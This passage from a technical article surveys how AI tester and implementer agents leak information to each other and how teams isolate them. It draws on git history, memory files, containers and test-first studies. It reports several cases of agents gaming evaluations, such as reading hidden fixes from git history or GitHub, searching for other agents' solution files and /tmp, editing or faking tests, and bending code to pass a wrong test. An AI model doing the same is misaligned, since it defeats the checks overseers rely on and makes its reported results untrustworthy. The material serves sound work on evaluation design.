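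As an invented example, suppose that when the program is faulty, the orchestrator writes "over 100" 80% of the time and otherwise repeats the specification's "100 or more". Testers who read "over 100" expect the correct price of 90 euros at the boundary 30% of the time, and testers who read "100 or more" do so 95% of the time. Overall, testers expect the correct price 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 95%, or 43%, of the time. If the orchestrator always writes "100 or more" when the program is correct, the figure is 95%, so the code has changed the result by 52 percentage points through the orchestrator's wording.

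An orchestrator that hasn't read any code might also carelessly shorten "100 or more" to "over 100". The tests would be just as wrong, but this would not be a leak, because the same mistake would happen even if the program were correct. Copying the specification word for word prevents both errors.

A better handoff contains only the specification, the interface and the command that runs the tests:

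```
Specification:
Orders of 100 euros or more receive a 10% discount.
Smaller orders receive no discount.

Interface:
price_after_discount(order_total)
Takes the order total in euros.
Returns the amount to pay in euros.

Test command:
pytest tests/test_pricing.py
```

A team can put the general instruction to write tests in the subagent's own definition and reuse it for every task. The specification and interface should come from files that existed before the code. If the orchestrator rewrites them from memory after reading the implementation, it can easily reintroduce the phrase "over 100". In Claude Code, a script can avoid this by starting a separate session with the handoff as its prompt, so no agent that has read the implementation rewords it.

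The test command still lets the tester see what the program returns. If the boundary test fails, the tester should report the failure and keep the expected value of 90.

None of the experiments discussed so far isolates the effect of an orchestrator's summary. The summary condition of Konstantinou and colleagues comes close, but their tester had also read the code. Song mentions an earlier pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later agents could see the earlier conclusions and simply confirmed them. That result is in the expected direction, but Song does not rely on it. An experiment that isolated the effect would give fresh testers either the original specification or an orchestrator's summary, vary the code that the orchestrator had read, and keep the code away from the testers. The formula above shows how a summary could plausibly cause harm, but not how often real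 orchestrators write misleading ones.

There is better evidence that detailed handoffs can be useful. *DPIAgent* (2026) describes an agent that investigates a reported bug and then writes a test to reproduce it. Before writing the test, it must write a summary with the bug's location and cause, the expected and actual behaviour, a way to trigger the bug, relevant existing tests, and a plan for the new one. A test counted as successful if it failed on the buggy code and passed after the official fix. On 433 real bug reports, removing the summary lowered the success rate from 79.0% to 75.5% with Claude Opus 4.5 and from 74.3% to 70.9% with GPT-5-mini.

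This agent kept its full investigation in context in both conditions, so the experiment measures the benefit of writing a plan, not the harm of a leak. ("Isolate" in its method refers to removing the agent's search tools when it starts writing the test.) The task also differs from conformance testing because it starts from a report that something is wrong. Still, the summary usefully records expected behaviour separately from actual behaviour, whereas "discount for orders over 100 is done" doesn't distinguish between them. An orchestrator that must pass on information about existing code could at least label it as a description of the code, although the tester would no longer be independent.

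### Messages after the tester has started

Even after a clean handoff, the orchestrator can leak information to the tester in later messages. Claude Code's subagents can receive messages while they work, and they treat messages from the agent that launched them as normal instructions, including mid-task corrections. If the orchestrator writes "your test at 100 is failing, the discount starts above that", the tester has good reason to change the test's expected value.

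Some subagents can also message each other. In Claude Code, a subagent with the messaging tool gets a list of the other named agents in the session, so a tester could ask the implementer about an unclear point in the specification, such as what should happen at exactly 100 euros. But the implementer can only give its own reading, and the two agents are then likely to share a misreading. The tester should instead ask whoever owns the specification, and the answer should go into the specification for both agents to read.

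When Claude sends a message to a subagent that has finished, the subagent resumes with its full history, including earlier tool calls, results and reasoning. If the orchestrator resumes the implementer and asks it for tests, the implementer and tester roles again share one conversation, although the log may show a separate task called "write tests".

Developers cannot always read what one agent told another. OpenAI's multi-agent interface encrypts the records of messages between agents, and the sample record of a subagent's creation also shows an encrypted task message. A developer can see that the orchestrator started a tester and how much history it copied, but not how it described the job. OpenAI says the event stream in its separate Agents API includes text between agents when available but does not provide a full transcript. If a team's barrier depends on the wording of the handoff,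 it helps to have an ordinary program write it and save a copy.

### Instruction and memory files

Many projects keep standing instructions for agents in files named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which typically hold build commands, style rules and notes about how the system works. According to Anthropic, an ordinary Claude Code subagent starts without the main conversation but loads all the instruction files that the main conversation loads. It also gets a summary of the repository's state with recent commits, whose messages may describe the code.

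Suppose the implementer finishes the discount and adds a note to CLAUDE.md saying "Discounts apply only above 100 euros." Every tester that starts afterwards has the faulty rule in its context, where it looks like an official instruction. This may be worse than seeing the code, because a tester might question a condition in a program but has less reason to question a project rule. The note also outlasts the conversation, so it can affect testers weeks later. None of the experiments above tested this, but teams can easily avoid it by keeping descriptions of behaviour out of the shared files or by letting only the owner of the specification add them.

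Claude Code's `omitClaudeMd` setting starts a custom subagent without the user's and project's instruction files. But files that an organisation's administrators manage centrally usually still load, and so does the CLAUDE.md of any subdirectory the tester works in, if it has one. The setting also removes useful material, such as a rule that all prices are in euros, which then has to go in the handoff.

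Memory files hold notes that agents keep from one session to the next. An ordinary subagent does not receive the main conversation's automatic memory, but a developer can give a subagent its own. Each new session then starts with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the subagent's memory file, whichever comes first. A tester that once saw the program return 100 at the boundary could save this as a fact about the project and use it as an expected value the next time. Anthropic recommends storing such memory with the project by default so that a team can share it, but this also lets other agents edit it.

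Turning on memory for a subagent also makes Claude Code automatically enable the tools for reading, writing and editing files, so that the subagent can manage its notes. A developer who had left out the reading tool to keep the tester away from the source code could therefore restore it by accident.

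## What can a tester learn from the repository?

A tester with a fresh context and a clean handoff usually still works in a copy of the project, where it can open files, search them and run commands. If the implementer has already finished the faulty discount code, the tester could come across the wrong boundary in any of these places:

| Place | What the tester might find |
|---|---|
| Source file | The condition `order_total > 100` |
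| Docstring or comment | "Applies the discount above 100 euros" |
| Caller of the function | A checkout page with the text "Spend more than 100 euros to get 10% off" |
| Existing test | The implementer's own `assert price_after_discount(100) == 100` |
| Build output | A compiled copy of the code, or a log in which an order of 100 costs 100 |
| Commit message | "Apply discount above 100" |
| Diff | The new condition, marked as an added line |
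| Another branch | The implementer's version of the file, even if the tester's own folder lacks it |
| Shared temporary folder | A scratch script that prints the prices of several orders |
| Session store | The implementer's saved conversation, with its reasons for the condition |

An existing test or a log gives the wrong expected value outright, while a condition or comment only suggests it. The tester can come across any of these without looking for them. For example, it may search the project for `price_after_discount` to find out how to import it, and the search prints matching lines from source files, callers and tests. If the production function raises an exception during a test, pytest, a widely used Python test runner, also prints the function's source code around the failing line by default.

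Build output is easy to overlook. When Python imports a module, it saves a compiled copy in a folder named `__pycache__`, and that copy can remain after someone deletes the source file. A short script can recover the condition from the compiled copy.

### Traces outside the function itself

Other files still reveal information about a function when its own code is hidden. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Koul et al., 2025) describes this problem in code completion, where a model writes the body of a missing function. Benchmarks for this task usually delete the function and let a system search the rest of the repository for context. The function's callers and tests are still there, although in real development they would rarely exist before the function does.

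In an example from Ma and colleagues, one file defines a function called `save` and another calls it. A program that analyses the code's structure can delete the call and the import, but it leaves a comment about saving to disk and a line that prints "saved". They therefore had an agent remove everything connected with the missing function from each repository, while keeping the rest of the project working.

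The researchers tested their own context-gathering system on 980 functions from 11 open-source projects. With the cleaned repositories, the smaller of two models wrote a correct function 27.9% of the time and the larger one 28.0%. When only the function was missing and traces of it remained, the figures rose to 30.9% and 34.3%. In that condition, the system also gathered its context at a later stage, so the traces may not explain the whole difference.

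These traces helped because they described a correct function. A tester who finds similar traces learns what the implementer wrote, which may be wrong. It matters when the traces appeared. If the shop's checkout page is older than the discount code, the page's text is separate evidence of what the shop wants. If the implementer wrote both together, the page probably repeats any mistake in the discount code.

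### How git keeps old and parallel versions

Most projects record their versions with git. Each commit is a snapshot of the project's files, with a message and a link to the commit before it. Git stores files, folders and commits as objects in a database, normally inside a hidden folder named `.git`. It identifies each object by a hash, a code computed from the object's contents. A branch is a name that points to a commit. When someone switches to an older commit, the visible files change but the database stays the same, so the newer versions remain available.

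Deleting a branch does not immediately delete its commits. Git keeps a local record, the reflog, of the commits that each branch has pointed to. It also normally waits weeks before discarding objects that no branch or record leads to. Until then, anyone who knows a commit's hash can print its contents.

Tools that run several agents at once often give each one its own worktree, an additional working folder attached to the same repository. This keeps the agents' file edits apart. The implementer can change `pricing.py` without changing the tester's copy. But all the worktrees share one database and one set of branches, so once the implementer commits its work to a branch called `implementer`, the tester can read it with ordinary commands:

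```
git log --all --oneline
git show implementer:pricing.py
```

The first command lists the commits on every branch, with the first line of each commit message. The second prints the implementer's version of the file. The tester may also be able to read uncommitted work, because `git worktree list` prints the locations of the other working folders.

Agents in separate worktrees may also share files on purpose. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave each worker agent its own worktree to prevent contamination between parallel experiments. All the workers also read one memory file that recorded which earlier ideas had succeeded or failed. This makes sense for agents that search for a better program together, but if a tester and an implementer shared such a file, information could pass between them despite their separate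 worktrees.

A separate clone has its own database, but by default it copies the history of every branch. A shallow clone copies only the most recent commits, although git ignores the limit when it clones from a plain folder path on the same machine. Exporting the files with `git archive` leaves out the history. For a new feature, the tester's export should come from the last commit before the implementer began.

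### Agents that found the answer in the history

Most documented cases come from benchmarks in which an agent has to repair a known bug, starting from a commit made before the real repair. If the repository also contains later commits, the agent can look up the repair instead of working it out.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) traces one such run. The bug description hinted that an old problem had returned, so the agent looked for the original fix. It found the commit with a single `git log` query for the issue number. Its edits followed that commit almost line for line and passed the developer's test. The paper calls this a reasonable strategy that a human developer would also use, and blames the benchmark's design.

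*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) measures how much such access can raise scores. The containers for 300 tasks in several programming languages still held the real repairs, because the cleanup code worked only for Python projects. Agents could use the pull request number in the task description to find the repair. Eight models attempted the tasks before and after a proper cleanup, and none scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 24 fewer tasks (8 percentage points), Kimi 2.6 solved 15 fewer (5 points) and Qwen 3.6-flash solved 6 fewer (2 points). The smallest of these drops could easily be chance.

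*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes the same weakness in the public containers of another benchmark, SWE-Bench-Pro, and distinguishes it from contaminated training data, since a model can read the repair during the task without having memorised it.

Benchmark designers have responded in two main ways. One is to delete the later history. Superconductor, a company that tests coding agents, keeps only the current branch and the commits leading to the starting point. It removes links to outside copies and all other branches, clears the reflog and deletes objects that nothing points to any more. Agents can still commit their work and consult the earlier history.

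The other response is to forbid commands. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, the CodeArts Model Team (2026) bans `git log` and `git show`. If an agent's software can't block them, the team searches the run's record afterwards and counts the run as a failure if either command appears. Deleting the data is the stronger measure, since `git diff`, `git blame` and several other commands can also reveal past versions.

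Neither measure covers copies elsewhere. Superconductor found an agent using GitHub's command-line tool to search for the pull request with the real solution. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* warns that an agent can reach the same fix through the history or a web search, so closing only one route is not enough. In a company, a tester with a login to the code-hosting service could read the implementer's pull request there, even if the history in the tester's local copy is clean.

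All of these agents were implementers, but a tester can use the same commands, and it has an ordinary reason to do so because recent changes show how to call a new function and which behaviour needs tests. Finding a benchmark's hidden repair raises an agent's score because the repair is correct, but the implementer's commit that a tester finds may be faulty. The benchmark results show that agents find and use what is in the history, but estimating the harm to tests requires experiments such as those of Konstantinou and colleagues.

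Deleting later history is also not always enough for a tester. If the tester starts from the implementer's commit, the current files contain the faulty code. If a bug has returned, an older commit that fixed it may already contain the answer.

### Shared folders and saved sessions

Agents can also come across each other's work outside the repository. For *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) ran agents in GitHub Copilot on thousands of small code-editing tasks, many in parallel. After OpenAI disclosed an incident in which agents had communicated across environments, the researchers checked their own records for similar behaviour.

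Some agents searched the computer for other agents' solution files. File permissions stopped them from reading those files, but every agent could use the shared folder `/tmp`, and some put intermediate work there. In 72 of about 43,000 runs, an agent queried Copilot's session store, a database of earlier sessions, for similar tasks. Filtering out every run in which an agent might have reached another agent's work in either place removed 11% of runs, though in most of those the agent used `/tmp` for harmless purposes.

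The researchers then repeated a smaller set of tasks in containers that exposed only the input code, with the session-store tool turned off. Accuracy and tool use followed the same patterns as before, so the leaks had not noticeably affected the results. The agents already solved most of the tasks almost every time, so they had little to gain from another agent's answer. A tester on the implementer's machine is at greater risk, because both work on the same function and anything the implementer leaves in `/tmp` is likely to be relevant.

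### Do descriptions of a change influence the tests?

A model can learn a lot from even a short commit message. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Regression Test Generation*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 36 bugs in eight programs, including JavaScript and PHP interpreters. For each bug, they used the commit that introduced it and the commit that fixed it. GPT-4o had to write an input that triggered the bug, and could revise it after feedback from test runs. They scored each input from 0, if it never reached the changed code, to 3, if it triggered the bug.

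| What the model had | Average score, commits that introduced bugs | Average score, commits that fixed bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Message and diff | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| Message only | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| Diff only | 1.36 | 1.05 |

The message alone was about as useful as the diff alone, but its wording mattered a lot. For one bug in the Mujs JavaScript interpreter, the original message mentioned uninitialised properties of `Function.prototype`, and the model's input reached the changed code without triggering the bug. When the researchers added to the message that the crash occurred on conversion to a string, the model wrote `String(Function.prototype)`, which triggered the bug.

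In this experiment, a program that detects memory errors decided whether a bug had occurred, so the model never had to state a correct result. The scores show that messages influence the choice of inputs, but not whether they affect expected values. In the discount example, a message that mentions 100 could help the tester by leading it to try an order of exactly 100 euros, but then mislead it about the price.

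Experiments on code review come closer to the question of expected values, because a reviewer has to decide whether behaviour is right. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether programs solved a given task correctly. They added comments that did not change what the programs did. One comment was "correct code", and others described the program's purpose inaccurately. For Python programs, they also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before giving its verdict. The table gives the percentage of programs Gemini judged correctly.

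| Comment added | Faulty programs, direct verdict | Faulty programs, test cases first | Correct programs, direct verdict | Correct programs, test cases first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 69.7 | 79.7 | 63.8 |
| "Correct code" | 51.8 | 63.0 | 88.1 | 71.9 |
| Wrong description | 76.5 | 73.2 | 68.8 | 60.5 |

The two-word comment made the model miss more faulty programs. Writing test cases first reduced that loss from 11.7 points to 6.7, but it also made the model reject more correct programs. The wrong descriptions made the model more likely to reject programs, probably because the programs no longer seemed to match their tasks. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may be less easily influenced.

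*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from later models. Telling a model that a file was free of a certain security flaw lowered its detection of flawed files from 97.4% to 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 95.7% to 88.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. Withholding descriptions of changes restored detection in review tools that such descriptions had misled. However, with neutral instructions, Sonnet and Opus also flagged about 96% and 88% of the repaired files, respectively, so their high initial detection rates were due in large part to flagging files whether or not they were flawed.

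None of these experiments tested whether a misleading commit message changes a tester's expected values. Still, a tester working from a specification seldom needs the implementer's commit messages, so a team loses little by withholding them.

### From an instruction to a separate container

The weakest barrier is an instruction such as "do not read the source code". It requires no setup and may stop a cooperative model from opening `pricing.py`. But the file remains readable, and the tester can break the rule by accident when a search or an error message prints part of the code. An instruction also has no effect on material that the agent's software loads automatically, such as the recent commits that Claude Code shows its subagents.

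Tool permissions are stricter. They specify which tools and commands an agent may use, and the agent's software refuses the rest. Some products also support hooks, which are scripts that run before an action and can block it. For example, *Test*, a published role definition for a tester in the coding agent OpenCode, denies all shell commands except a short list. The only git command on the list is `git diff --name-only`, which prints the names of changed files but not their contents. A further check discards the tester's output if the tester has edited anything other than test files.

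These rules are much better at keeping the tester from changing the production code than at keeping it from seeing that code. The tester can still search the source files and print differences between them. Its role definition tells it to read existing code to understand the interface and requires the handoff to include code snippets. For a new feature, the tester has no new code to copy because it writes its tests before the implementer starts, but for a bug fix, it reads the faulty code.

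A stricter list of commands would still leave a gap, because the tester has to run its tests, and a test is a program that can open any file its process is allowed to read, including the git database. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) used wrappers that intercept git and refuse to commit or push changes. A script could bypass such a wrapper by calling the real program directly, but Khatri did not depend on the wrappers to hide solutions. He also deleted the later history, removed credentials and links to outside repositories, and blocked access to GitHub.

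Another option is to give the tester an edited view of the code, in which placeholders replace the function bodies, as in the benchmark Req2Test-Bench. For the discount function, the tester would see only this:

```
def price_after_discount(order_total: float) -> float:
    """Return the amount to pay in euros."""
    ...
```

The view shows how to call the function without revealing the condition, but the remaining text can still reveal the faulty rule. A constant such as `DISCOUNT_ABOVE = 100` would do so, as would a docstring that the implementer wrote from its code. Callers and existing tests need the same filtering, for the reason Ma and colleagues found. The tester must also have no access to the original files.

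A container restricts the tester most, because it is an isolated environment with its own file system and holds only the project files that someone has copied or mounted there. Balepur and colleagues mounted just the folder with the input code and ran the agent as a user without administrator rights. In such a container, a tester can't read the implementer's worktree or temporary files even if it searches for them. It can still read everything in the mounted folder, including the history if a team mounts the full repository. It could also reach the code-hosting service if the network is on. Balepur and colleagues left it on, which an agent needs to reach a model hosted elsewhere, so a team would have to allow that connection and block the code-hosting service.

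Isolation is harder to maintain when the tests run, because they need the production code. If the code is in the tester's container, the tester can read it. A team can instead have the tester write its tests in one container and have an ordinary program run them in a second container that holds the code. The tester then learns only what that program reports, though even a short report can reveal the price that the code returned.

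### Two authors who share a contract

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete process for separating the tester and implementer roles. The researchers used it to build FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 programming tasks. Each task needs tests and a reference solution, a working implementation that proves the task is possible. Different agents write the tests and the solution, and both work from a frozen specification called the contract. The table summarises what each role may read and the limits on it.

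| Role | May read | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Source and feature authors | Public feature requests and the initial repository | No private test or reference material, and no solutions from agents under evaluation |
| Contract author | The sources, the planned feature, the order of its stages and a report on the environment | The same |
| Dialogue author, who writes the simulated user's requests | The frozen contract and background for the user's story | No hidden tests and no reference solution |
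| Test author and test critic | The frozen contract, initial repository, environment, list of stages and test files | No reference code, diffs or results from running it |
| Reference author and reference critic | The frozen contract, initial repository, environment, list of stages and their own workspace | No tests, test data, expected values or test results |
| Adjudicator | The contract, structured test results, and summaries of the tests and changed files | No write access to both sides, and no unrecorded transfer of private work between them |
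| Human reviewer | The contract, tests, reference solution and execution records | No unrecorded edits |

Suppose the shop's discount were a FeatureLoop task. The contract author would record that an order of 100 euros must cost 90, that smaller orders must get no discount, and which existing behaviour must stay the same. The author would also record how to observe the result and which design choices are open. A separate reviewer would check the contract against the original requests before it is frozen.

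The test author then writes its checks in its own workspace, and a critic with the same restricted access reviews them. The researchers run the finished tests on the project's later public history and drop the task if somebody has already published a complete solution. The reference author starts only after this check, so there is no reference code to leak when the tests are first drafted.

Next, a program runs the tests on the reference solution at each stage. The tests for a new feature must fail on the version before that feature and pass on every version after it. This catches a test that passes whether or not the discount exists. For some tasks, the researchers also checked whether the tests rejected deliberately faulty programs and accepted alternative correct ones.

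If the reference solution charges 100 euros for the boundary order, the test fails, and somebody has to decide which side is wrong. In an ordinary coding session, an agent might change whichever is easier. In FeatureLoop, if the tests are wrong, only the test side changes, and if the reference solution is wrong, its author writes a new version. If the contract is ambiguous, its author revises it, and the steps that depend on it start again. Here, the contract states a price of 90 euros, so the reference author must correct the code.

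The researchers enforce the separation with different views of the repository, tool permissions and separate sessions. By default, the two sides also use models from different families. The separation is most fragile at the adjudicator, which receives information from both sides after the tests are written. If it explains a failure carelessly, it could reveal to the test author what the reference code does. Limiting the adjudicator mostly to structured results and summaries reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

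Feng and colleagues don't compare their tests with tests whose author had seen the reference code, so their process is an example of careful design but doesn't measure its benefit. The process was also selective, with 61 of the 123 runnable candidate tasks passing the final review. The test author and the code author can both read the initial repository, which is safe for a feature that doesn't exist yet. If the faulty discount were already in that repository, the test author could read it there, and a team would have to hide the old code as well.

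## Does writing the tests first prevent the leak?

A tester can't read code that nobody has written yet. If it finishes before the implementer starts, the team needs no container or edited view of the source to keep new code away from it. In terms of the definition, the test suite T is complete before the code C exists, so T stays the same whatever program the implementer writes. Writing tests first helps for the same reason as hiding the code, which raised fault detection from 14% to 25% for Konstantinou and colleagues. It helps only as long as the implementation stays out of the tester's context.

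### Red and green steps

In test-driven development, a programmer writes one small test and watches it fail (the red step), writes just enough code to make it pass (the green step), tidies the code and starts again. For the shop, the first test might check that an order of 100 euros costs 90. It fails because `price_after_discount` doesn't exist yet. Once it passes, the next test might cover an order of 99 euros.

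The red step shows that a test can fail, but not that its expected value is right. Before the function exists, a test that wrongly expects 100 at the boundary fails just like one that correctly expects 90. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article on martinfowler.com, adds that a failure proves little unless someone checks its cause, which nobody does when the same agent writes the test and confirms that it failed.

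The cycle also does little to prevent the leak, because only the first test comes before any code. When an agent writes its test for 99 euros, its context already holds the function from the previous round, including any wrong condition. A tester that has to be independent should write the whole suite before coding begins.

### How the implementation can still reach the tests

An orchestrator may plan the implementation before it starts the tester. If its task message to the tester contains a mistaken rule from that plan, such as "apply discount above 100", the tests can repeat the mistake even though no code exists yet. In the definition of independence, C therefore has to include plans and design notes as well as the finished program. If C means only the program, the definition misses this case, because replacing the program later can't change tests that are already complete.

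Bug fixes and refactoring (changing a program's structure while keeping its behaviour) both start from existing code, so the team still has to hide that code from the tester if it wants the tests to be independent of it.

The tests can also change after the code fails them, since editing a test is the quickest way to make the suite pass. Writing the tests first therefore doesn't guarantee that the final suite is independent. In *Augmented Coding*, Beck describes building a data-structure library with an AI assistant and refusing shortcuts such as disabled tests.

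Finally, a single agent that writes the tests and then the code carries any misreading of the task into both. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *TDD-Agent* and tried it on 455 functions missing from real Python projects. In most of its failures, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's tests, which the agent never saw. Some of the agent's tests had wrong expected values, and others were correct but too weak to expose the fault. Writing the tests first can't prevent this, because the agent misunderstands the task before it writes anything.

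### Frozen tests and the specification

Writing the tests first prevents the leak under three conditions: the tester works from the specification without seeing a plan or old code, the tests are frozen before coding begins, and only the specification can justify later changes to them.

An invented example shows why the last condition matters. Suppose a specification has two possible readings, the tester picks the right one 80% of the time and the implementer 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 24% of cases only the code is wrong, and in 14% only the test is wrong, so their first drafts disagree in 38% of cases. In another 6%, both pick the wrong reading and therefore agree. The outcome depends on how the team settles disagreements.

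| Rule for a failing test | Cases that end with wrong code and a passing test |
|---|---|
| Change the test to match the code | 30% |
| Change the code to match the test | 20% |
| Check the specification and correct whichever is wrong | 6% |

Freezing the tests with no way to correct them amounts to the middle rule. That rule is better here than letting the code win only because the tester is more reliable than the implementer. The last rule depends on whoever checks the specification reading it correctly, and even then it misses cases where both agents made the same mistake.

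An experiment by Yu and colleagues is evidence against freezing an agent's own tests without such a check. The table gives the percentage of functions that passed the projects' tests.

| What the agent did | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote code once, without tests | 68.4 | 73.6 | 53.0 |
| Reviewed and revised its code, without tests | 72.1 | 81.5 | 54.1 |
| Wrote tests first and could not change them | 70.1 | 79.6 | 57.4 |
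| Wrote tests first and could revise both | 78.2 | 90.8 | 59.3 |

With frozen tests, two of the three models did worse than when they only reviewed their code. Letting the agent revise the tests also improved them. Over successive rounds, more suites passed on the correct program, and the suites caught more seeded faults. The agent broke good code to satisfy a bad test, or discarded a good test, in only 3% to 8% of failures.

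The experiment measures the quality of the code, though, not the independence of the tests. The frozen condition also stopped the agent from adding tests, so some of the benefit of revision may have come from new tests rather than corrected expected values. The agent that revised the tests had just written the code, so a passing suite is weak evidence that the code is correct. A team that wants to revise its tests and keep them independent can let someone other than the code's author decide disputed expected values, as FeatureLoop does with its adjudicator.

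*Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) describes a framework that enforces the freeze in software. A person approves the specification and a list of tests, and the framework records a hash of both to detect later changes. During coding, an ordinary program runs the steps in order, flags any attempt to delete or weaken a test, and records success only when the tests have passed. When a later requirement replaces an earlier one, a separate step may change only the tests that the new requirement makes obsolete. For example, if the shop raises its threshold to 200 euros, the test that expects a discount at 100 should change. The framework refers disputes it can't resolve to a person.

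Hartman contrasts this with frameworks that rely on instructions, such as superpowers, which has a strict test-first rule that the agent can ignore by editing the tests. Consort's approval step may also have a gap, because it freezes a list of tests. An entry such as "check the boundary order" would leave the expected value undecided until some code exists, unlike "an order of 100 costs 90", which states the value. Hartman has not yet measured whether Consort produces better software, and presents that claim as a hypothesis for a planned experiment.

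### A fix and its test from the same agent

Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) compared test-first and test-last order directly in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*. They gave Google's internal repair agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 120 human-reported bugs from the company in six programming languages. For each bug, they withheld the developers' fix and a test that reproduces the bug. The agent made 20 attempts per bug, of up to 25 steps each, under each of five instructions: write only a fix, write only a test, write both with the test first, write both with the test last, or write both in any order.

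A fix counts as plausible here if it passes the developers' test, and a test counts as plausible if it fails on the buggy code and passes on the developers' fix. Agents that wrote both a fix and a test produced at least one plausible fix for about as many bugs as agents that wrote only fixes. They also produced at least one plausible test for about as many bugs as agents that wrote only tests. Agents that were free to choose the order did best at producing a plausible fix and a plausible test in the same attempt.

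| Measure | Free order | Test first | Test last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a test file before any other file | 25% | 79% | 4% |
| Test plausible, if it reproduced the bug and passed on the agent's own fix | 45% | 53% | 44% |
| Fix plausible, under the same condition | 45% | 53% | 45% |
| Test plausible, if the fix was plausible | 39% | 33% | 54% |

The percentages for editing order cover attempts that edited at least one file, and the others cover attempts that the agent finished before the step limit. The agent usually began with the fix when it could choose the order. Even when instructed to write the tests first, it still began with a file other than a test in about a fifth of attempts.

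Tests that fitted the agent's own fix were more likely to fit the developers' fix too if the agent had worked test-first (53% against 44%). Test-last agents produced tests that fitted their own fixes for the most bugs, as expected if they shaped each test around the fix they had just written. A leak would produce both results. But among attempts with a plausible fix, test-last agents had a plausible test far more often (54% against 33%). Missing tests may explain part of that gap, because agents often treated tests as temporary and deleted them before finishing.

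The study measured how often repairs succeeded, and it can't show how much independence writing the tests first provides. In every variant, one agent wrote both the test and the fix in one context, with the buggy code in view. Each agent also had instructions to analyse the cause and write a plan before editing any file, so a test-first agent could already have its fix in mind when it wrote the test. Cheng and colleagues examined 63 failed free-order attempts and found cases where the agent had fitted the fix to its own test, or the test to its own fix, and had stopped looking for problems once the test passed.

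### Test-driven development inside one agent

The experiment in *TDD inside the agent loop* is much smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote solutions to one small, one medium and one large programming task, all new code. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the solutions without knowing how Sonnet had produced them. Each of the five batches had two solutions from runs instructed to use test-driven development and two from runs without that instruction. One batch also had two solutions from runs that wrote the tests first but did not alternate between tests and code.

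Opus usually ranked the solutions from ordinary runs slightly higher, but the evidence is weak. There were only five batches, and three of them used the same two ordinary solutions to the medium task. Opus reversed the order of those two solutions between the first of these three batches and the other two, so small differences in rank mean little.

Writing the tests first did not prevent circular tests. In one test-driven run, the tests ran the program's own code to produce the "expected" answer. In another, the program added a headcount to a total in dollars, and a test required the wrong total. Agents also sometimes skipped or faked the red step, in which a new test should fail before the code for it is written, or wrote so much code at once that the next test passed immediately.

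The article reports no meaningful difference in mutation scores, the percentage of mutants that the tests catch. In the first medium batch, the ordinary runs scored 84% and 90%, and the test-driven runs scored 81% and 77%. After the author improved the test-driven instructions, two new runs scored 90% and 81%. These scores don't show whether the tests were independent, because mutation testing normally starts from the existing program, including any bugs. In the shop example, a test that expects 100 at the boundary passes on the faulty program and catches a mutant that changes the price there, so it raises the score even though it would fail if the bug were fixed.

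Test-driven runs used 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as ordinary runs, although the count overstates the extra cost because much of that text was cheap to reread. The two runs that simply wrote the tests first used fewer tokens than either ordinary run on the same task. The extra tokens therefore seem to come from alternating between tests and code in small steps, which an information barrier doesn't require.

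Long instructions about test-driven development can also do harm. In *TDAD* (2026), such instructions raised the rate at which a small model broke existing behaviour from 6.08% to 9.94%. The paper attributes this to the instructions taking up context the model needed for the repository, and to the model attempting larger changes without knowing which existing tests were at risk.

### A tester that finishes first and never sees the code

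*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes SecGent, a system that comes much closer to a real barrier. SecGent first searches a public catalogue of software weaknesses for the five most relevant to the task. A testing agent receives these weaknesses, the specification, the function's signature and the details needed to run it. The agent writes one test function for normal behaviour and one for a security weakness, each of which can check several inputs. A program checks that the tests are well formed, gives the agent a second attempt if necessary, and then freezes the tests.

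A coding agent writes the program only after the tests are written, and it doesn't see them. If the program fails, the coding agent receives error messages and can propose up to two repairs. SecGent keeps a repair only if it makes a failing test pass without making a passing one fail. The testing agent never sees a program or the results of running one, so nothing the coding agent does can change the tests. The two agents can still share a misreading, since they run on the same model and receive the same list of weaknesses.

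On 119 tasks in five programming languages, SecGent with Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote code that was both correct and secure 92.1% of the time, against 87.9% for the best alternative, a coding agent paired with a reviewer. Removing the repairs guided by the tests lowered SecGent's success rate from 92.1% to 89.4% with Sonnet 5.5, from 77.1% to 72.3% with Gemma 4, and by smaller amounts with the other three models. Feedback from the tests therefore helped, but there was no version in which the testing agent had read the program, so the results don't show whether hiding the code from the tester helped.

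The results also show that a wrong test can lead the coding agent to break a correct program when the test is frozen and nobody can correct it. Across all five models, SecGent kept 291 repairs. According to the benchmark's own tests, 71 of them turned a failing program into one that was correct and secure, and 11 did the reverse. One of those 11 tasks was to return the output of a command that lists a directory's contents. The generated test wrongly expected the directory's own name in the output too. The original program was correct, but the coding agent added an invented entry to the list, and SecGent kept the change because the test now passed. An appeal to the specification would have corrected the test instead.

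### When the tests come first but check too little

Tests can be weak even when they are written from a good specification before any code. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026), agents rebuilt ten standard Linux tools from their manuals. One stage turned each manual into a list of features and a set of tests, and a later stage wrote the code. The agents could not read or run the existing tools.

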